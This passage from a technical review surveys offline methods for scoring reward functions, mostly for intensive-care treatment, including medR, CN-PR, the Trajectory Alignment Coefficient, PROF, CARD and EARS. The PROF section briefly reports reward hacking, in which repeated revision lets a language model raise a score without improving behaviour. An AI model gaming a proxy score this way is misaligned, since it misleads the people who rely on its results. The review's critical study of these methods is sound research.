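The treatment cost doesn't cancel out in the same way. In the sepsis reward that Xu and colleagues publish as a sample, the potential always lies between 0 and 1, so improvement over the whole stay can add at most 1 to the return. The highest dose of intravenous fluid subtracts 0.25 an hour. Four hours at that dose are enough to cancel the largest possible improvement, and a full day subtracts 6. The prompt asks for balanced components, and the code limits each one to a similar range, but only the cost accumulates from hour to hour. Among patients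 who receive a lot of treatment, differences in return will therefore reflect mainly the amount of treatment. Because sicker patients usually receive more, such a return could correlate with survival even if the health terms were useless.

### Three scores for each candidate

The *survival score* compares the return with a trajectory score G, which combines survival with the stability of the patient's organ function:

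$$G(\tau) = Y + \frac{n}{T}$$

$$J_{\text{surv}} = \rho\,(R_\tau, G(\tau))$$

Here Y is 1 if the patient survived and 0 otherwise, T is the number of steps in the stay, and n is the number of those steps at which the SOFA score is less than 2 points from its baseline, the score on admission to intensive care. R_τ is the candidate's return for the stay, and ρ is a correlation. Xu and colleagues do not specify whether ρ is a Pearson or rank correlation, which could matter if a few patients have extreme returns.

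The *confidence score* is meant to favour rewards that give less credit for decisions based on old measurements. If U(τ) is the average number of hours since the last reading, taken over all selected measurements and all steps, then

$$J_{\text{conf}} = -\rho\,(R_\tau, U(\tau))$$

Clinicians usually measure sicker patients more often. A candidate reward function could therefore get a high confidence score by giving sicker patients higher returns, but this would tend to lower its survival score.

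The *competence score* concerns how much health a patient gains for the treatment received. H(s) is a health index between 0 and 1, averaged over the selected measurements. A value inside the normal range counts as 1, and one that lies outside by half the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of values) counts as 0.5. At each step, the efficiency of treatment is

$$E_t = H(s_{t+1}) - H(s_t) - \alpha\,\bar a_t$$

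where ā is the size of the dose and α is 0.1. The competence score is the correlation between a candidate's return and the efficiency over the stay:

$$J_{\text{comp}} = \rho\,(R_\tau, E_\tau)$$

### Choosing between candidates

The candidate with the highest survival score may do badly on the other two. Xu and colleagues therefore use NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm for problems with several objectives, to find the *Pareto frontier*. This is the set of candidates that no other candidate matches or beats on every score. They then choose the candidate on the frontier that is closest to an ideal point.

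Suppose there are three candidates. The ideal point has the best value any of them achieves on each score, which gives (0.74, 0.56, 0.66).

| Candidate | Survival | Confidence | Competence | On the frontier? | Distance from ideal point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.50 | yes | 0.23 |
| B | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.66 | yes | 0.08 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.64 | no | not needed |

Candidate C is eliminated because B is better on all three scores. A falls short of the ideal by 0.16 on both confidence and competence, so its distance is √(0.16² + 0.16²), or 0.23. B falls short only on survival, by 0.08, so its distance is 0.08 and it is selected.

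The weight given to each score does not affect the frontier, but it does affect the last step. Measuring distance this way treats a loss of 0.1 on survival as equal to a loss of 0.1 on confidence. If differences in the survival score counted three times as much, B's distance would be 0.24 and the procedure would select A. The choice between A and B is therefore partly a clinical judgement about how much each aim matters, even though the procedure has no step for making one.

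### Results on three treatment problems

Xu and colleagues applied medR to three sets of intensive care records:

| Treatment | Database | Patients | Features | Possible actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluids and vasopressors for sepsis | MIMIC-IV | 7,501 | 46 | 25 combinations |
| Mechanical ventilation | eICU | 2,168 | 41 | 18 combinations of settings |
| Renal replacement therapy (dialysis) | AmsterdamUMCdb | 857 | 18 | a continuous flow rate |

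They used 70% of the patients to train policies and split the rest equally between developing the reward, testing the reward and testing the policy. For dialysis, that leaves only about 86 patients to test the reward.

They also ran an ablation study, removing one part of the system at a time to see how much it contributes. Each table cell lists the survival, confidence and competence scores, in that order.

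| Version | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feature selection | 0.61 / 0.47 / 0.55 | 0.65 / 0.77 / 0.55 | 0.50 / 0.46 / 0.42 |
| Without the potential | 0.44 / 0.50 / 0.65 | 0.41 / 0.24 / 0.49 | 0.54 / 0.32 / 0.48 |
| Without the three aims | 0.56 / 0.54 / 0.56 | 0.60 / 0.74 / 0.59 | 0.52 / 0.70 / 0.58 |
| Full medR | 0.68 / 0.57 / 0.69 | 0.69 / 0.82 / 0.61 | 0.60 / 0.66 / 0.60 |

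The full version has the best result in eight of the nine comparisons. The exception is confidence in the dialysis task, where leaving out the three aims raised the score from 0.66 to 0.70. Removing the potential hurt the results most overall, and in the ventilation task it cut the confidence score from 0.82 to 0.24. That drop is hard to dismiss as chance, but differences of a few hundredths in the dialysis task may be chance because it has so few patients. The table shows which parts of medR help a reward score well on these measures. It doesn't show whether they also help train better policies, for which Xu and colleagues rely on off-policy estimates.

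### How the survival score treats recovery

The formula for G has an odd consequence, for example when two patients both survive and both have a SOFA score of 10 on admission.

| Patient | SOFA readings | Readings less than 2 points from baseline | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays equally ill | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 5 of 5 | 1 + 1 = 2.0 |
| Recovers | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 | 1 of 5 | 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 |

The patient whose organs recover gets a much lower trajectory score than the one who stays ill, because the formula uses the absolute difference from the baseline and so treats improvement like deterioration. A patient whose SOFA score stayed at 10 until death would get 1.0, only 0.2 less than the patient who recovered.

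A sensible candidate reward function would rank the two survivors in the opposite order. In the sample sepsis reward, the organ function score rises from 0.37 to 0.82 as SOFA falls from 10 to 2, but stays at 0.37 for the patient who does not improve. This disagreement lowers the candidate's survival score. The effect could be large because survival varies little when most patients live, so the SOFA term may account for much of the variation in G.

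Xu and colleagues describe this term in words as a measure of the *increase* in SOFA. If their code counts only increases, both patients get 2.0 and only the printed formula is wrong. Even then, a patient who recovers would get no more reward than one who stays equally ill.

The factor δ in the reward also distorts the ranking of different patients. In the sample reward, the potential halves every 48 hours. For a patient whose condition stays at 0.8, it falls by 0.4 in that time, while for a much sicker patient who stays at 0.2, it falls by only 0.1. Ignoring treatment costs, the healthier patient therefore has the lower return. The penalty for delay may still be useful for choosing how to treat a single patient.

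### Overlap between the design and the scores

The prompt instructs the language model to write rewards with survival, confidence and competence components, and the three scores measure these same qualities. The formulas are also similar. SOFA is among the selected measurements in all three tasks and is also part of G. Both the reward and the confidence score penalise old readings. The efficiency E is the change in a health index minus a penalty for the dose, and the reward has the same form but uses a health potential instead of the index. A high competence score may therefore show little more than that the language model followed its instructions.

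Xu and colleagues argue that they can use the same scores for selection and evaluation because they compute them from fixed data and keep reward selection separate from policy training, so a policy can't influence the scores. They also test on different patients, which guards against candidates that succeed by chance on one group. Neither precaution helps if the scores are a poor measure of what makes a good reward.

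The ablation gives some idea of how large the effect is. Leaving the three aims out of the instructions lowered the survival score by about 0.10 on average, competence by 0.06 and confidence by 0.02. Most of the score remained, though this version still had the potential and the selected measurements. A more independent comparison is with a simpler method, in which GPT-5 wrote a reward from only a description of the sepsis task and a list of features. That reward scored 0.73 on survival, the score closest to the ground-truth outcome, compared with 0.68 for medR. It scored lower on competence, 0.50 compared with medR's 0.69, but only medR's prompt had mentioned that aim.

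The scores also seem to have influenced how the language model wrote the published sepsis reward. Comments in the code attribute some settings to the "best confidence anchor" and others to the "best competence anchor". This suggests that the model combined parts of earlier high-scoring candidates. If so, any flaw in the scores could have shaped the reward directly.

### Keeping mortality out of the reward

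A reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death will correlate strongly with survival because it is calculated from survival. So will the rewards from another method that Xu and colleagues tested, in which a language model distributed +15 points over the steps of a survivor's stay and −15 over those of a patient who died. They acknowledge that such rewards have high survival scores by definition, so when they plotted returns against death rates, they compared medR only with a reward that also left mortality out.

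medR leaves death out of its reward for two main reasons. Survival is a noisy sign of good treatment, and a system that learns from it may become "superstitious", repeating decisions that merely happened to precede a good outcome. Using the final outcome also introduces hindsight, since nobody knew it when making the decisions. medR instead rewards improvements in the patient's condition and uses mortality as the measure of fitness for judging the reward, following Singh and colleagues' distinction between reward and fitness.

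This separation also makes the survival score more informative, because a candidate's correlation with death is then not built into its definition. The separation is incomplete, since the language model is given each measurement's correlation with death when it selects measurements. That is a legitimate use of past data if the final test uses different patients. The survival score still cannot show whether a reward should include mortality, because candidates that include it start with an advantage.

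### Learning a reward from discharge summaries

Another way to avoid relying on survival alone is to use a richer description of each stay. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses clinicians' discharge summaries in a method called Clinical Narrative-informed Preference Rewards (CN-PR). Mengling Feng worked on both CN-PR and medR. In CN-PR the language model evaluates past patients, whereas in medR it writes the reward.

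The data came from 25,370 intensive care stays in MIMIC-IV. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each discharge summary and rated the stay from 1 to 5. It gave 1 to a sudden death that might have been avoidable, 2 to a death after a long and largely irreversible decline, 3 to survival with severe lasting complications, 4 to a partial recovery and 5 to a good one. The model also gave each summary a relevance score from 0 to 1 for how much it revealed about sepsis treatment.

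Three clinicians independently rated 150 of the summaries. The main measure of agreement was weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones and is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. It was 0.910 between the model and a clinician and 0.917 between two clinicians. The exact ratings matched in 72.2% and 73.6% of cases, respectively. The model's ratings seem about as reliable as a clinician's, although part of the agreement is easy to achieve because the summaries normally show whether the patient died, which alone separates ratings of 1 and 2 from the rest. Agreement on relevance was lower, with a kappa of 0.661 between model and clinician and 0.684 between clinicians.

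Tan and colleagues then formed pairs of patients with different ratings and trained a neural network to give the patient with the better rating a higher return. The network assigns a reward to each state and action, and R(τ) is the sum over the stay. The probability that stay i is better than stay j follows the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons:

$$P(\tau_i \succ \tau_j) = \frac{e^{R(\tau_i)}}{e^{R(\tau_i)} + e^{R(\tau_j)}}$$

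If the two returns are equal, the probability is 0.5. If stay i has a return 2 points higher, it is about 0.88. Apart from a term that keeps rewards small, training minimises the following loss over all pairs:

$$w_{ij}\log\!\big(1 + e^{\,m_{ij} - (R(\tau_i) - R(\tau_j))}\big), \qquad w_{ij} = \Delta_{ij}\,\eta_i\eta_j, \qquad m_{ij} = m_0 + \alpha\Delta_{ij}$$

Δ is the difference between the two ratings, and η is the relevance of each summary. The margin m, which has fixed constants m₀ and α, pushes the returns further apart when the ratings differ more. The weight w sets how much each pair counts. A pair rated 5 and 2, with relevances of 0.9 and 0.8, has a weight of 3 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 2.16. A pair rated 4 and 3 with the same relevances has a weight of 0.72.

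On test patients, the average learned reward had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the ratings. The network could therefore recover much of the ratings' order from vital signs, laboratory results and treatments, without seeing the summaries.

### Rankings that change with the outcome

Tan and colleagues compared five reward designs: CN-PR, CN-PR without the relevance weights, a reward for survival only, and two hand-written designs. One hand-written reward uses SOFA and lactate, and the other uses NEWS2, a hospital warning score based on vital signs. Both also include a final term for survival or death. As a control, the researchers trained a further version on ratings they had shuffled among the patients.

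The table gives the Spearman correlation between each reward's return and six measures of how the stay went. Support-free days are days in the first week when the patient was alive and not on vasopressors, mechanical ventilation or renal replacement therapy. The discharge score runs from 0 for death or hospice care to 7 for going home. A good reward's return should correlate positively with these two measures and negatively with death and time in shock.

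| Measure | CN-PR | CN-PR without relevance | Survival only | SOFA and lactate | NEWS2 | Shuffled ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | −0.57 | −0.55 | −0.64 | −0.63 | −0.48 | 0.03 |
| Support-free days | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.22 | −0.06 |
| Time until shock resolves | −0.22 | −0.19 | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.12 | 0.10 |
| Discharge score | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.41 | −0.02 |
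| Fluid dose | −0.18 | −0.16 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Vasopressor dose | −0.30 | −0.26 | −0.15 | −0.08 | −0.17 | 0.12 |

The survival-only reward ranks first of the five when the outcome is death, but CN-PR beats it on support-free days, recovery from shock and the discharge score. The order of the hand-written rewards also changes with the outcome. SOFA and lactate come second for death but last for recovery from shock, where NEWS2 does better. These rewards have no single ranking until somebody decides which outcome matters most. Basu, Romero-Soriano and Precup argue in *Reward the Reward Designer* that reward design for healthcare needs proper benchmarks. On this evidence, such a benchmark would have to choose its outcomes before anyone saw the candidates' scores.

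The survival-only reward's lead on death is largely a matter of definition, and −0.64 is about as strong as the correlation could be. When all returns differ, even a reward that ranks every survivor above every patient who died has a Spearman correlation with death of only

$$-\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$$

where p is the death rate. In this cohort p is 15.3%, which gives −0.62, and tied returns can make the figure slightly stronger. By the same reasoning, CN-PR's −0.57 corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.96. CN-PR therefore separates survivors from deaths much better than a correlation of 0.57 might suggest.

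NEWS2 does worse on death even though its reward includes a penalty for it. The penalty is only 1, and the reward subtracts the warning score divided by 20 at every step without a death. A patient with a constant warning score of 5 loses 0.25 per step, so four such steps lower the return as much as a death. Survivors with long stays can easily have lower returns than patients who died quickly.

CN-PR's training signal also overlaps somewhat with the outcomes used to evaluate it. Its ratings distinguish deaths from survivors, and the prompt for the ratings includes guidance on where patients went after discharge, which is exactly what the discharge score measures. The correlation of 0.59 is therefore less impressive than it looks. Support-free days are a somewhat better test, though they also count only days on which the patient was alive. Recovery from shock depends less directly on survival,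 and CN-PR leads there too, but with a correlation of only −0.22. The negative correlations with treatment doses are harder to interpret, because sicker patients receive more treatment whether or not it helps them.

The shuffled ratings produced no correlation larger than 0.12, so the other results probably did not come from the network's design or from adding up rewards over stays of different lengths. Shuffling cannot rule out that they came from overlap between the ratings and the outcomes, because it removes that overlap along with all the other information in the ratings.

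All of these correlations compare different patients, so a reward function could score well by reflecting how sick patients are, even if it took no account of treatment. Tan and colleagues partly addressed this by varying the doses in their model while keeping patient severity within a given range. For patients with a SOFA score below 5, CN-PR gave lower rewards for higher doses. For those above 15, it gave higher rewards for moderate treatment than for minimal treatment. Both patterns are medically plausible, but the records do not show what would have happened to the same patients at other doses.

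### Results from a second hospital

Tan and colleagues repeated the comparison on 4,404 sepsis patients from Amsterdam. The Amsterdam database lacked some of the original measurements, so they trained a new CN-PR reward on the MIMIC-IV patients using only measurements found in both databases, then applied it to the Amsterdam patients without further training. The Amsterdam database also lacked discharge destinations.

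| Measure | CN-PR | Survival only | SOFA and lactate | NEWS2 | Shuffled ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death | −0.69 | −0.76 | −0.72 | −0.56 | 0.06 |
| Support-free days | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.04 |
| Time until shock resolves | −0.36 | −0.27 | −0.20 | −0.26 | 0.04 |
| Fluid dose | −0.17 | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Vasopressor dose | −0.45 | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.34 | 0.06 |

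The survival-only reward again predicted death best, and CN-PR was again ahead on both measures of recovery. This pattern held in another country without retraining, which is good evidence that CN-PR had not simply learned the practices of one hospital. However, its lead over the survival-only reward on support-free days shrank from 0.10 to 0.06.

Most of the correlations were stronger in Amsterdam, but the rewards did not necessarily work better there. The higher death rate, 21.9%, raises the limit on the size of the correlation for untied returns from 0.62 to 0.72. The survival-only reward's correlation went from −0.64 to −0.76 with the same definition. Correlations with death can therefore be used to compare candidate rewards on the same patients, but they are not directly comparable between hospitals with different death rates.

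## Scoring a reward function by its agreement with preferences and demonstrations

Without recorded outcomes to correlate with returns, researchers can show people pairs of trajectories and ask which they prefer, or collect expert demonstrations. A good candidate reward should give a higher return to the preferred trajectory, or to the expert's. Unlike EPIC and STARC, this method needs no reference reward, but it relies on the judgement of the people or language models that supply the comparisons.

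### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to measure how closely a reward function's ordering of trajectories matches a person's. It is Kendall's tau-b, the version of Kendall's tau that allows for ties:

$$\sigma_{\text{TAC}} = \frac{P-Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

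P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y₀ is the number tied only in the person's ordering.

Their example is a self-driving car. A safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked has a return of 0, and a crash has a return of −50. A fourth option is a gamble with a 90% chance of the safe trip and a 10% chance of the crash. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The two rankings agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

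Without the gamble, the coefficient would be 1. The reward ranks the three certain outcomes correctly, but its penalty for crashing is too small. The penalty would have to exceed 90 for the reward to rank staying parked above the gamble. Comparing only individual trajectories can't reveal this kind of fault, which matters in medicine because most treatments have uncertain outcomes.

Ties also lower the score. A reward that gives 1 for the safe trip and 0 for both parking and crashing gets two of the three certain pairs right and ties the third. Its coefficient is 2/√(3 × 2), or 0.82.

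Multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes the coefficient. Muslimani and colleagues proved that, for trajectories that never end, potential-based shaping also leaves the coefficient unchanged if the two members of every compared pair have the same distribution of starting states. If the distributions differ, shaping with some potential will reverse the pair's order. The coefficient does not require a complete ranking, so a researcher with hospital records could meet the condition on starting states, at least approximately, by comparing only patients who arrived in a similar state.

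### How many trajectories, and how varied

People can rank only a few trajectories, so Muslimani and colleagues tested how closely scores from small sets of trajectories match those from a set of 1,200. They scored 54 reward functions for a version of the food-and-water grid that Singh and colleagues had used. With 12 trajectories, the average Kendall correlation with the scores from 1,200 was 0.83, which means that about 11 in 12 pairs of reward functions came out in the same order. With 25, it was 0.93.

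These small sets were unusually informative because the researchers drew equal numbers of trajectories with low, medium and high scores on the true objective, which requires access to that objective. They warn that trajectories from one part of the state space may not reveal misalignment elsewhere. Comparisons drawn from hospital records, for example, may never reveal that a candidate rewards a treatment clinicians avoid.

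### Two studies with practitioners

In the first study, 11 reinforcement learning practitioners were shown pairs of reward functions for the same grid and chose one reward function from each pair. Each participant worked under three conditions. To judge which reward function in a pair was better, the researchers trained agents on both, using three learning algorithms and a range of settings.

| What participants saw | Chose the better reward | Workload (1 to 7) |
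|---|---|---|
| Reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Also the coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Also the coefficient and a plot of the two rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

The improvement is large, but the choices were rather extreme. In 11 of the 12 pairs, agents trained on the worse reward averaged fewer than 2 steps without hunger, compared with 30 to 52 for the better reward. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps people avoid rewards that fail outright, but provides little evidence about whether it helps them choose between two reasonable ones. Participants also received a "domain expert" ranking that the researchers had generated from the true objective rather than collected from a person, so it contained no mistakes.

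The follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), used real judgements and a harder task. One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of clips from Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and picked the better attempt in each. Another 11 practitioners then tuned the eight weights of a reward function to match these preferences. All 11 could see the returns their weights gave to 15 of the pairs, and six also saw the coefficient.

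Policies trained on the final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts for the group with the coefficient and 20% for the group without it. The difference was statistically significant in a one-sided test, but the groups were tiny. One complete success and four complete failures would give the control group's average of 0.20 and standard error of 0.20. Participants who saw the coefficient adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others, so it did not save much work.

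### Training a reward on the measure

This labour led Muslimani and colleagues to automate the tuning. The coefficient itself is unsuitable for gradient-based training because it changes only when a pair switches order. They replaced it with a smooth approximation called Soft-TAC and trained reward models to minimise

$$1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\,y\tanh\big(\alpha(G_1-G_2)\big)\big]$$

Here G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if the person preferred the first and −1 otherwise. As α grows, the expression in brackets approaches 1 for every correctly ordered pair and −1 for every wrongly ordered one, so the average approaches the coefficient.

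The usual alternative to Soft-TAC is the cross-entropy loss based on the Bradley–Terry model, which is similar to the loss used for CN-PR. Suppose the reward model ranks a pair in the opposite order to its label, with a gap of 10 points. Under cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to that gap is nearly at its maximum. Under Soft-TAC with α = 1, it is almost zero. The small gradient is useful if the label is wrong, but if the label is right, training may never correct the model's error.

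The difference was clearest in the racing game Gran Turismo 7, where the preferences favoured faster laps. Training with Soft-TAC gave progress along the track a weight of 7.0, while cross-entropy gave it only 0.5 because misclassified pairs cancelled out the others. The resulting policies averaged 270.7 seconds a lap with Soft-TAC and 277.7 with cross-entropy. In other tasks the advantage was smaller or uncertain. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the return was 1,011 with Soft-TAC and 991 with cross-entropy, both far below the 2,540 from training on the true reward.

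### Inconsistent preferences

The coefficient assumes that a person's preferences are transitive. If somebody prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no reward function can match all three choices, and the best possible score is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. A low score may therefore reflect inconsistent preferences as much as a poor reward function.

Random mistakes do less damage to a ranking of candidates. If a person mislabels a fraction e of the pairs at random, and there are no ties, every candidate's expected score is multiplied by 1 − 2e. With 10% of labels wrong, a perfect reward function would score 0.8 on average, and one that would score 0.5 with correct labels would average 0.4. The order of the expected scores stays the same, but telling close candidates apart takes more comparisons.

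Muslimani and colleagues proved a related result for Soft-TAC. As α tends to infinity, label noise does not change which reward function scores best, provided that every label is more likely to be right than wrong and that some available reward function fits all the correct labels. Systematic mistakes break the first condition. If labellers consistently prefer smooth-looking motion to motion that completes the task, the candidate that rewards smoothness will score best, and collecting more labels from them will only make the result look more certain.

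### Ranking rewards with one expert trajectory

Demonstrations require less labelling. Sun, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *PROF*, rank reward functions using a single expert trajectory. They assume that the expert should score at least as high as any other recorded trajectory, and higher than a copy of its own trajectory with random noise added. Each candidate receives a *dominance score*:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of recorded trajectories with } R \le \lambda \;+\; \text{share of noisy copies with } R < \lambda\big)$$

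R is a trajectory's return under the candidate reward function. The threshold λ is slightly above the expert's return, with a tolerance of 1%, because other recorded trajectories may be equally good. The researchers make 10,000 noisy copies by slightly changing the observations and actions at every step except the last. If 95% of the recorded trajectories and 80% of the copies fall below the threshold, the score is 0.875. Computing the score takes a few minutes and doesn't require training a policy.

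The tolerance lets some useless reward functions score well. Suppose a reward function gives 1 point for every step, and the expert trajectory lasts 1,000 steps. The threshold is then 1,010. Every noisy copy has a return of 1,000, as does every recorded trajectory of the same length, so if no trajectory is longer, the reward function gets the maximum score of 1. A language model is unlikely to write this reward function, but a reward function with a large bonus for staying upright and a small bonus for moving forward could score well for the same reason.

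PROF uses the score to improve rewards as well as to rank them. A language model writes five candidates, compares the best with the worst, and writes five revisions. After each round, the system keeps the highest-scoring reward found so far, so the dominance score can never fall. However, the trained policies can still get worse from one round to the next, as the table of total benchmark scores shows.

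| Reward used for training | Locomotion (9 tasks) | Mazes (6 tasks) | Hand manipulation (8 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No revision | 686 | 398 | 129 |
| One round | 725 | 406 | 124 |
| Two rounds | 719 | 409 | 150 |
| Three rounds | 700 | 404 | 131 |
| True reward | 692 | 378 | 116 |

Most of the totals are higher than those from training on the true reward, which is possible because denser rewards can be easier to learn from. But results fell in all three domains by the third round, even though the dominance score had not fallen. Sun and colleagues suggest that further revision risks reward hacking, where the language model raises the score without improving the behaviour. Their main results use one round for locomotion and two for the other domains, which is where the totals peak, but someone who couldn't test policies would not know to stop there.

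### How good the expert has to be

The demonstration does not have to be excellent. In one dataset of a simulated running robot, the chosen "expert" trajectory scored 45 on a scale where 100 is expert performance. A policy trained on PROF's reward scored 54, because the reward function described the task rather than just measuring similarity to the demonstration.

The demonstration has to be the best trajectory available, or close to it. For the locomotion and manipulation tasks, the researchers picked the trajectory with the highest true return, but true returns are supposed to be missing in this setting. A user would have to rely on somebody's reputation or judgement instead.

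Hospital records pose a further difficulty because some patients arrive sicker than others. A sensible reward function could well give a mildly ill patient under routine care a higher return than a patient with septic shock under excellent care, and PROF's score would penalize the function for this. As with preferences, the comparison is fair only between patients who were similarly sick on arrival.

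### Rejecting rewards before training

*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes CARD, a system that uses a test requiring little compute to select which reward functions to train on. The test requires trajectories labeled as successes or failures, and it treats every success as preferable to every failure. Under the strict definition, every success must have a higher average reward per step than every failure. In practice, a reward function passes if it ranks the success above the failure in more than 80% of cases.

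CARD trains a policy on the first reward function and stores the resulting trajectories. When a language model revises the reward function, CARD rescores the stored trajectories and checks how often successes outscore failures. If the revision passes, CARD trains a new policy on it. Otherwise, it skips the training and gives the language model that rate as feedback. After two rounds of revision, the final reward functions matched or beat those of human experts on 10 of 12 simulated robot tasks. CARD used about 14,000 tokens per task, compared with 663,000 for Eureka, though most of that saving came from writing far fewer candidates.

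The test compares average reward per step because successful attempts often end early. Suppose a robot earns 1 point per step in a success that takes 50 steps, and 0.6 per step in a failure that lasts 200. The failure has the higher total, 120 against 50, but the success has the higher average, so the reward passes. However, a policy maximises the total. Unless discounting is strong, this reward would teach the robot to linger near the goal without finishing, and a screening test ought to catch that. The test also cannot be run if the first policy never succeeds, because there are no successes to compare with the failures.

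### Preferences over imagined trajectories

Recorded trajectories may be too few or too similar to separate the candidates. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* describes a method called EARS that doesn't use them. Two copies of a language model, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, first agree on a small set of measurable features and a plausible range for each. The system then makes up trajectories by drawing a total for each feature from its range. A labeller compares pairs of these trajectories, and the system fits feature weights to the answers.

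Suppose a reward function for pandemic lockdown rules subtracts c for each unit of critical illness and s for each unit of strictness. Plan A has 3 units of illness and 10 of strictness, and plan B has 5 and 4. If the labeller prefers A, then 3c + 10s must be less than 5c + 4s, so c is more than three times s. The system next picks a pair of plans whose ranking varies most across the weights that are still possible. The plans in each pair differ in at most two features, to make them easier to compare.

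The researchers tested EARS on pandemic policy, insulin dosing and traffic control, with two true reward functions for each. They measured the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient between the learned and true rewards on 500 simulated trajectories. For comparison, they asked a language model to write the reward directly, giving it no description of the objective, a realistic description, or a very detailed description based on the true reward's code.

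The detailed description often did not help. For the insulin reward that prioritised health, the coefficient was 0.16 with no description, 0.27 with the realistic one and 0.21 with the detailed one, all with large errors over three runs. This may be partly because the true reward uses a logarithmic formula with exact constants, while the detailed description mentioned only a non-linear transformation. The detailed description did help when the objective was simple, raising the coefficient from 0.67 to 1.00 for a traffic reward equal to the vehicles' average speed.

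EARS did much better on the health-focused insulin reward, reaching 0.85 when a language model labelled the pairs according to the realistic description. It also beat direct prompting in most other cases, though not for one of the traffic rewards. The researchers ran another version in which the true reward supplied the labels, but they had to translate that reward into the new features by fitting it to the same 500 trajectories they used for evaluation, so those results are probably too favourable. No people labelled imagined trajectories, some of which are physically impossible, so it is unclear how well people could judge them.

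### When the writer is also the judge

In EARS, the same language model, Gemini 3, designed the features and labelled the preferences. If it misinterprets the objective, the features and labels may contain the same mistake, and high agreement between the reward and the labels will not reveal it. EARS takes a majority vote over three answers to each question, which reduces random errors but not errors that all three answers share.

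In the insulin task, the model wrote a poor reward from the realistic description, but with the same description it compared trajectories well enough to produce a good one. The pandemic results are less reassuring. One of the two true rewards adds a penalty for tightening restrictions when infections are low. With the detailed description, EARS scored 0.71 on the reward without this penalty and 0.32 on the one with it. When the labels came from the true reward, the features reached 0.73 on the reward with the penalty. Even allowing for the favourable test, this suggests that the model's judgements were weaker than the features.

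*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) presents LEARN-Opt, a method in which language models write both the reward functions and the metrics for judging them, using only a description of the system and the task. These metrics replace the human-written fitness function in Eureka. LEARN-Opt trains a policy on each candidate reward and applies the metrics to the policy's behaviour, so its scoring is not offline. The best rewards it found performed as well as Eureka's or better, but the average candidate failed and the search needed several runs.

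Training a policy does not remove the risk that the reward and the metric share an error. If a language model interprets "keep blood pressure stable" as "keep it constant", it may write a reward and a metric that both give high scores when a patient's pressure stays dangerously low. A policy trained to keep it there would then pass the test. PROF and CARD are less exposed to this risk because the language model writes only the reward, and the standard comes from an expert's trajectory or a record of success. Where a language model must judge the comparisons, people can label a sample of them independently, as the clinicians did with 150 discharge summaries for CN-PR. The sample should include cases where the candidate rewards disagree, because those comparisons decide the ranking.

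## How off-policy evaluation differs from scoring the reward

Most of the scores described so far rate a reward function without training a policy on it. Off-policy evaluation (OPE) starts from a policy. It takes a policy π and a fixed reward R, and estimates the return that the policy would earn:

$$V_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The subscript π means that the policy chooses the actions, although the available records come from clinicians who often chose differently. Off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimates the value of a given policy under a fixed reward, whereas reward scoring tests whether the reward ranks behaviour in the same order as the true outcome does.

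An accurate off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimate of a policy's value can be useless for judging the reward. Suppose a reward gives one point for every hour without vasopressors. A policy that never prescribes them earns the maximum, and OPE might estimate its value perfectly, even though patients in septic shock would die under that policy.

| | Off-policy evaluation | Scoring the reward |
|---|---|---|
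| What stays fixed | the reward | the recorded behaviour |
| What it compares | policies | reward functions |
| Inputs | a trained policy, recorded trajectories with a reward at every step, and often the clinicians' action probabilities | candidate rewards, recorded trajectories, and outcomes, preferences or a demonstration |
| Main assumption | clinicians sometimes took the actions the policy would take, and the recorded state includes whatever influenced both treatment and outcome | the order of recorded trajectories carries over to the behaviour a new policy would produce |
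| Cost | training a policy on each reward, then fitting further models to evaluate it | adding up rewards, which takes minutes |
| Typical failure | a handful of patients determine the estimate, or a model guesses the effect of untried actions | the reward reflects how sick patients were, or fails on behaviour missing from the records |

Xu and colleagues call medR's three scores an "off-policy evaluation functional", but the scores are correlations over stays that clinicians managed. They aren't off-policy because no second policy is involved. Xu and colleagues do off-policy evaluation later, when they compare the trained policies.

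### Reweighting recorded patients

*Importance sampling* gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. For each patient i, we divide the policy's probability of each recorded action by the clinicians' probability of it, and multiply the ratios over the whole stay:

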